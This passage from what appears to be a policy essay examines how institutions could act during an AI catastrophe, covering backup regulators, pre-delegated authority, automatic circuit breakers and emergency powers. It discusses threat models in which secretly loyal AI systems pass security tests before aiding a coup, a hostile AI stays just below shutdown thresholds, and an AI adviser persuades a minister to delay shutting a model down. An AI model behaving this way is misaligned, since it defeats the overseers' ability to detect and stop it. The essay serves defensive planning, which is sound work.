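A little arithmetic shows how much depends on whether failures share a cause. Suppose an institution has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the five conditions in a crisis. The figures in this calculation are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

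An institution that looks fairly reliable on every count would therefore fail about four times in ten. This result depends heavily on the starting figure. If each condition holds 80 per cent of the time, all five hold together only 33 per cent of the time, but if each holds 99 per cent of the time, all five hold together 95 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the institution has two emergency centres, either of which could run the response, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once 1 per cent of the time. But if 30 per cent of each centre's failures come from something that disables both, such as a bad software update, that shared cause disables both 3 per cent of the time. Separate causes disable both about 0.5 per cent of the time (7 per cent of 7 per cent), so the total is about 3.5 per cent.

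| Share of failures with a common cause | All five conditions hold | Both emergency centres fail | All three fail, if there is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 67% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| All | 90% | 10% | 10% |

A backup is useful only when it works while the main system doesn't, and a common cause makes both fail together. Adding a third centre hardly helps, because the same cause disables it too. Separating the two existing centres would help more. If only 10 per cent of their failures had a common cause, both would fail at once 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for three centres that share more causes of failure.

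Common causes have the opposite effect on the five conditions, because an institution that has lost one of them already cannot act, and losing three more makes little difference. If each condition fails in ten of 100 crises and the failures are scattered at random, about 41 crises contain at least one failure, and the institution works in the other 59. If all five conditions fail in the same ten crises, it works in 90.

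Multiplying probabilities therefore makes a long chain of requirements look more fragile than it is. Suppose a government needs all 12 capabilities, as in the hardest scenarios of Mengesha and colleagues, and 30 per cent of the failures come from one cause that removes all 12. Its chance of having every capability would then rise from the earlier figure of 28 per cent to about 39 per cent, which is still poor.

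Accident records may not show how often two systems would fail together in an attack. A flood is unlikely to strike one centre on the coast and another in the mountains on the same night, but an attacker can choose to hit both, so distance alone gives little protection against an attack.

### Persuasion and forged orders

An institution could keep all its buildings and computers and still make the wrong decision because an AI system had persuaded its officials. Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how worrying this is. In one of them, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than a change in what people say they think.

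In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.

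The two studies are therefore compatible. AI seems to persuade people well when it argues with them directly, but badly when it slips its case into conversations about other things, so a secret campaign to influence a whole ministry looks less plausible than many people fear. But if a minister asks an AI adviser whether to shut down a model, the adviser could still persuade them to wait with a long, well-informed argument.

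Neither experiment tested anything like that decision. People may change their minds easily about an economic policy they have seldom considered, and an official in an emergency has colleagues, lawyers and rivals who can object. Persuasion would be harder if a decision needed approval from two people, at least one of whom had not been talking to the AI system.

A forged order is simpler because it doesn't have to change anyone's opinion. The recipient only has to believe that it came from the right person. Norwegian sea captains faced this problem in 1940, and most of the fleet still escaped. AI makes such forgeries easier to produce and more convincing, but there are old defences. A night manager at a data centre can hang up and call the regulator back on a number from a printed list, or ask for a code word agreed in advance.

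Those checks take time, which may already be short. They can also lead the manager to refuse a real order if the regulator's phones are down and the manager can't confirm it. An attacker might need only a few convincing fakes to make people doubt every genuine instruction that followed.

### A coup from inside

Sometimes the danger comes from the people in charge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed many helpers, including soldiers who could refuse to fire and civil servants who could refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that did their work might make them unnecessary.

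They describe three ways this could happen:

- A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him or her.
- The head of an AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty. For example, military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army has deployed them.
- A few people in a company or government have sole access to AI with superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking. They use it to build up their power until they can stage a coup.

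These possibilities are a particular problem for emergency plans, because the plotters might hold the powers that the plans create. A president could declare that a rival company's model was out of control, order its shutdown, and put a loyal model in charge of the networks the first one had been protecting. Cloud companies that had practised obeying such orders quickly would help the plot without realising it.

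Still, the argument depends on governments first handing a great deal of force to AI systems. As long as human soldiers guard the bases and human engineers run the power stations, a plotter needs their cooperation. Armies have their own reasons to be careful with weapons that might be secretly loyal to a supplier. Plotters would also run a serious risk that the AI systems, with few human helpers to check them, would keep any power they gained.

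Competition offers some protection too. If several companies have models of similar strength, a government facing a coup may be able to get help from one that the plotters don't control. That protection would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, for instance by automating its own research.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to adopt rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would protect against accidents as well as coups, because a faulty update from one supplier could not disable every critical system. But each additional supplier is another company an attacker could infiltrate, so each supplier's systems would need to work without the others'.

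Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so its likelihood is a matter of judgement. The occupation of the Netherlands is a partial precedent for what might happen after one. The occupiers still needed Dutch officials and police, and more of them could have refused to cooperate, an option that an AI system loyal to the occupiers would not have had.

### Institutions that stay open but stop serving people

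Institutions might also gradually become less responsive to the public, without a coup or even an emergency. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, governments would have less reason to care what people wanted.

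Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies to states that live off oil. A government with oil money depends less on taxpayers, and it can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies might similarly look after those companies first.

Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was, until they were approving decisions they no longer understood. People might be pleased for a while, because crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, people eventually lose basic freedoms or can't afford food and energy, and no longer have a way to force a change.

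The five conditions could easily miss this. A regulator might seem to meet all of them, even integrity, since nobody had bribed or infiltrated it. There would be no moment at which to use an emergency plan. Mengesha and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they found no indispensable capability for one of their scenarios about concentration of power. They concluded that either their list had a gap or the problem fell outside emergency response.

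One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is that voters who saw their wages and influence shrinking might interrupt AI progress while they still could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Another objection is that oil does not always make governments unresponsive. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

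Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying, and countries that hold back may fall behind their rivals. These pressures make resistance harder but not hopeless, especially if it starts early. The Norwegian example also suggests that the strength of a country's institutions before the money arrives makes a large difference.

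### A history written by survivors

Past crises are a limited guide to whether institutions would survive an AI catastrophe, because few of them were extreme. Most damaged one country or left the major governments able to meet. The world wars and COVID-19 reached much further, but some powerful states could still act. No modern crisis has stopped every major government from working at once.

A short run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose a researcher found 20 comparable disasters, and the national government survived all of them. Even if the true chance of collapse were 14 per cent each time, there would be about a one in 20 chance of 20 survivals in a row, so the record would be consistent with either a very low risk or a substantial one.

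The record also comes mostly from survivors. Britain could hold a COVID-19 inquiry because it still had judges, civil servants and archives, and Japan could investigate Fukushima for the same reason. States that collapse often leave fewer documents and nobody with the authority to collect them. If 20 out of 100 crises destroyed the government, but historians had good records of only five of those collapses and all 80 survivals, the collapse rate would appear to be about 6 per cent instead of 20. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no historians, so its absence from the record is very weak evidence that it can't happen.

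Other biases make institutions look worse than they are. Investigators write long reports about failures, while a regulator that prevents a crisis may never appear in a study of crises. Planners can also give too much weight to the most recent disaster. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios American officials used in the years after the 11 September attacks involved terrorism. These biases partly offset the effect of collapses missing from the record, but probably not for the worst disasters, where the missing cases matter most.

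History is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating probabilities. A broken fuel pump and missing legal powers hampered Fukushima's emergency centre, and someone could check an AI emergency centre for similar weaknesses now. But nobody can tell from the historical record how often such a centre would fail at the same time as its backup, suppliers and foreign counterparts.

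## What would a plan that needs fewer intact institutions look like?

A plan that needs fewer intact institutions would settle before a crisis who replaces people who can't act, what others may do without asking, which systems stop automatically, and how everyone else copes without instructions. Governments and companies have tried all four measures, mostly to prepare for nuclear war, reactor accidents and market crashes. These measures still needed institutions in ordinary times to write the rules, pay for the backups and test them.

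### Successors and spare governments

The United States has a list of 18 people who can take over if the president dies, starting with the vice-president and the Speaker of the House of Representatives and ending with the cabinet. One cabinet member stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address. The rules work better for deaths than for injuries. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, but the Constitution has no procedure for a vice-president in a coma.

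Congress is harder to replace. Most state governors can fill an empty Senate seat at once, but only an election can fill a seat in the House. Under a 2005 law, states normally have 49 days to hold these elections if more than 100 seats are vacant. The House needs a majority of its living members to do business. If 425 of its 435 members died, six of the surviving ten could meet and vote, but if 300 were alive but in hospital, the House could not do business. Its rules let it stop counting members who can't attend, but only after at least four days, and lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows this.

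Reformers wanted temporary members to serve until the elections. In 2004 the House voted down a constitutional amendment that would have allowed this, partly because nobody had ever served in the House without being elected. That objection is reasonable, but without temporary members, a handful of survivors might pass laws for the whole country for weeks.

An AI regulator could name deputies without amending a constitution. Each member of a five-person commission might have two alternates in different cities, who could vote once the member had been silent for two hours, without anyone having to prove that the member was dead.

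Moving leaders to safety takes time as well. From the early 1960s the government kept a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia. The hotel was about four hours' drive from Washington, but a Soviet missile would have reached the city in about half an hour. The bunker also depended on secrecy, so the government gave it up after the Washington Post revealed it in 1992.

Estonia has moved records rather than leaders, keeping copies of important state data on its own servers in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets chosen for backup, including the population and land registers, court files and the treasury's information system. The treaty, which appears in a bill in Luxembourg's parliament (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi portant approbation*, 2017), bars Luxembourg's police and officials from entering the premises without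 Estonian approval, except in an emergency such as a fire. It also bars Luxembourg's courts from seizing the equipment. Either country must give 24 months' notice to end the agreement.

A copy of the pension records is not much use if nobody can pay the pensions. *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care* (ERR News, 2018) reported that Estonia's data embassy would hold only backups at first and run services later. That work was still in progress in 2026, when *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026) described a plan to run all essential public services from abroad if Russia occupies the country or destroys its data centres. Estonia is building the new systems on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms as well as a state-owned one.

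A country can also fail to carry out a good plan within its own borders. Estonia's National Audit Office found in 2026 that officials had not always fixed the problems exposed by exercises on data outages. The emergency plan also set priorities for restoring connections but gave telecoms companies no instructions for carrying them out.

An AI regulator could copy the basic idea fairly cheaply by keeping its contact lists and copies of companies' response plans in a friendly country, and giving a few staff there the legal power to send orders. Those staff would depend on the host country, and cloud companies would need to know beforehand that orders from abroad might be genuine.

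### Permission given in advance

A successor still has to learn that he or she is in charge. Pre-delegation, which Norway's parliament used in 1940, avoids this step.

In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if the United States or its forces came under attack and the commanders couldn't reach him in time. This made it less useful for the Soviet Union to kill the president. But in January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The following year Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks made unauthorised use harder, but the weapons could then be used only if someone with the codes survived and got a message through.

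Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters of instruction by hand, one for the commander of each submarine that can carry nuclear missiles. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and using the commander's own judgement. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

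No American commander used Eisenhower's authority, and no British commander has opened a letter in earnest. Pre-delegation therefore need not lead to disaster, but we don't know whether it would work, because nobody has had to decide whether the government was really gone.

In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for cyberattacks, giving defenders legal authority in advance to act within hours, with a review afterwards. Some of the group would gain from extra spending, since it includes the head of Estonia's cybersecurity agency and staff of Nortal, a technology company that sells to the public sector. Still, the proposal addresses a real problem, as Fukushima showed when the delegation of authority never reached its emergency centre.

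For AI, a cloud company might hold a sealed instruction to isolate a model if the regulator has not answered for an hour and the developer confirms that the model has escaped. If the instruction did not require the developer's confirmation, anyone who could cut the regulator's telephone lines could shut down the model.

Sweden's leaflets on what to do in a war tell the public that any announcement that resistance should end is false, so nobody has to deliver that instruction once a war begins. A government could likewise tell data centres in advance that any message cancelling a shutdown is false if it arrives within the first 24 hours. An attacker could not then reverse the shutdown with a forged message, but the government could not reverse a mistaken shutdown during those hours either.

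### Triggers that need no decision

Some safety systems work without anyone having to activate them. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If instruments detect a dangerous condition, or the power to the magnets fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

Automatic shutdown has a good record, but it can fail. In February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open when they should have shut down a reactor, and an operator shut it down by hand about half a minute later. At Fukushima, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. This gave operators time, but the fuel was still producing heat that people and equipment had to remove, and three of the reactors melted down after the tsunami disabled the cooling.

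Stock markets have similar devices, called circuit breakers, which American exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash. The exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened after 15 minutes each time.

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From the start of 2016, a 5 per cent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only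 two percentage points would close the market until the next day, which gave investors a reason to sell at once. The regulator suspended the mechanism, conceding that it had done more harm than good but denying that it was the main cause of the slump.

A later study of trading within those days found no sign that the limits had drawn prices towards them, so the popular explanation may be wrong. Either way, the regulator was still working, so it could abandon a bad rule within days. If a faulty trigger shut down thousands of AI systems during a crisis that had also disabled the regulator, somebody else would need the authority to switch the trigger off.

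Triggers for stopping AI systems have two further difficulties. A stopped reactor is usually safer than a running one, but stopping an AI system that schedules hospital operations could hurt patients. A hostile AI system, unlike a share price, might also learn the threshold and stay just below it.

### Coping without orders

People can also prepare to work without instructions. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A hospital that keeps paper forms but never practises with them would probably do less well if its computers failed.

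Giving local officials the authority to act on their own also helps. The US Coast Guard lets local commanders launch rescues without waiting for headquarters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people while other agencies were still arguing about who was in charge. Its crews had boats, helicopters and training, which many local officials would lack in an AI emergency.

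Switzerland makes private companies hold reserves of fuel, medicines and staples such as sugar, rice and cooking oil. The food reserves usually cover three or four months and are already in warehouses around the country, which helps a lot if the government's networks fail. But companies need the government's permission to draw on the reserves. A standing rule that released them after, say, three days without contact would remove that dependence.

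Raieste and colleagues propose that a government first designate a "Minimum Viable State", the few functions whose loss would threaten lives, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state, and then rehearse a fallback for each. Protecting these few functions is more realistic than trying to protect everything. In an AI emergency, for example, a city might let its parking system fail as long as ambulances could still find patients.

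In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that individuals, companies, local governments and states can all contribute to this kind of resilience. He expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and thinks countries that can absorb them may overtake rivals that developed advanced AI first. If he is right, governments have a self-interested reason to prepare, which is often more reliable than a public-spirited one.

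### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher combines several of these designs in his plan for a loss of control. He distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, from adversarial cases, where an AI system deliberately resists human control. Accidents call for circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, because disconnecting the systems stops the trouble. Because an adversary adapts, officials should authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift.

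The most severe measures could do enormous harm. Shutting down power would disrupt food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare for damage from the response as well as from the AI system. A president who knows that hospitals have fuel and cities have food is more likely to order a shutdown when it is necessary. Such preparation is probably the most useful idea in the framework, because reserves of food and fuel would also help in a flood or a war.

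The table shows how far each part depends on governments.

| Measure | Who decides | Does it need a government during the crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop within one company | The company, in advance | No |
| Emergency shutdown across a country | A regulator | Yes |
| Shutdown across several countries | Their governments, under agreed rules | Yes, more than one |
| Escalation against a hostile AI system | Officials, up to the highest political level | Yes, until someone verifies that the danger is over |
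| Food, medicine and power reserves | Governments and companies, in advance | Only if using them requires permission |

For the most severe cases, where the framework depends most on governments, Gruetzemacher suggests in a footnote that there may need to be rules for shutting infrastructure down by default if nobody can reach the people who control it. This resembles the letters of last resort, but more people could act on it. It is also in tension with his warning that automatic triggers are generally a bad fit for the most drastic measures, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. An attacker who could cut communications might also trigger a nationwide blackout.

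Someone must also know whether the catastrophe is accidental or adversarial before choosing a response. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise waited a week to learn that AI agents were responsible for the attack. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the difference, and that he says little about the international cooperation his plan requires. He is also sceptical of American resilience plans, because the public can't tell whether those plans would survive a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

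### False alarms and scattered authority

Every design that makes it easier to act without an institution also makes it easier to act wrongly. If an automatic trigger gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days and a real emergency happens once in ten years, there will be three or four false alarms for every real emergency. If 100 companies each have such a trigger, one of them will have a false alarm about every ten days, and managers will be tempted to disconnect the trigger.

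Mistakes also last longer when people have planned how to start an emergency measure but not how to end it. In January 2018 a state employee in Hawaii sent residents a false warning of an incoming missile. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to residents' phones, partly because nobody had prepared a message for cancelling an alert. An AI circuit breaker therefore needs a tested reset procedure, and perhaps a short initial stop before a longer one.

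Spreading authority among many people raises the risk of a mistaken shutdown. If 50 data centre managers can each order a shutdown, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown that year is about 40 per cent. Requiring two managers to agree would prevent many of these mistakes, but one unreachable person could then block a necessary shutdown. A reasonable compromise is to let one person take small, reversible steps and require two for anything that could endanger lives.

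### Do emergency powers save lives?

Governments can also use an emergency to gain power. In 1930, after a hurricane hit the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law and imposed emergency taxes. He dominated the country until his assassination in 1961.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, tested whether stronger emergency powers save lives. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, each covering one country in a year when natural disasters affected at least one in 1,000 of its people. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and which powers it gained by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people affected and for differences such as income, population and type of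 government.

Countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers had more deaths from disasters, and the power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this link. How easily the government could declare an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths, but rights suffered more where declaring one was easy. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen their position.

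The link between emergency powers and deaths does not prove that the powers caused the deaths. That link was about as strong whether or not a government had declared an emergency, which is odd if using the powers causes the harm. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how much officials care about the public. And the study offers no direct evidence about a narrow power to stop an AI system, which is very different from a power to close newspapers. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that broad emergency powers save lives.

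Legal limits help only if governments obey them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 (about 13 per cent) unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocrats. Relying on a government's restraint would therefore be especially risky in an AI crisis that began with a disputed election or an attempted coup.

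One safeguard is to separate the person who declares an emergency from the person who gains power from it. In the Roman Republic, a consul normally named a dictator, who had to step down within six months. The system worked for about three centuries, until Sulla and Caesar revived the office with no fixed limit. For AI, a technical body might declare the emergency and a minister issue the orders, which might lapse after a week unless parliament renewed them. If parliament couldn't meet, an order to keep a dangerous model isolated might have to last longer, but powers over the press and elections should still expire.

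### Paying for a disaster that may never come

Backups also cost money that could save lives elsewhere. Suppose a second regulator costs $200 million a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster in which it would prevent $10 billion of damage. Its expected benefit from disasters is $100 million a year, half its cost. If its staff also prevented $150 million of damage a year by helping with ordinary outages and cyberattacks, the total benefit would be $250 million a year, and the regulator would be worth having.

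This is a good reason to prefer backups that people use in normal times. Regular use also reveals faults that an annual drill would miss. But it can expose a backup to the same failures as the main system, so some backups, such as printed contact lists and a radio link, should be kept separate from it even if they sit idle.

### If the government is gone, does any plan matter?

A country can lose its government temporarily, partially or permanently. The most extreme disasters may make any plan useless, but a plan could still help in other cases.

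| Kind of loss | Illustration | What still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A ministry loses its networks for four days | Automatic stops, advance permission and manual controls |
| Partial | The capital is cut off, but provinces and some ministers can act | Successors, spare sites and local authority |
| Permanent | No national government returns | Food reserves, surviving local governments and copies of records abroad |

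The strongest reply to the sceptic is that some losses are temporary. A plan for the four days when Fukushima's emergency centre had no working premises would have been valuable, even though Japan's government survived. In a partial loss, the danger is that the surviving officials contradict one another, so they need to know beforehand who outranks whom.

The sceptic is closest to being right about permanent loss. If a hostile AI system had permanently taken control of the world's infrastructure, a list of deputies would be worthless, and only prevention would have helped. But a national government could also disappear while most of its people survived, and they would need food and, eventually, proof of who they were and what they owned. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg covers a similar case. If the agreement ends and nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative, Luxembourg must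 protect Estonia's records as it would its own and hand them over only to a legal representative of Estonia. The treaty doesn't limit how long Luxembourg must wait for one.
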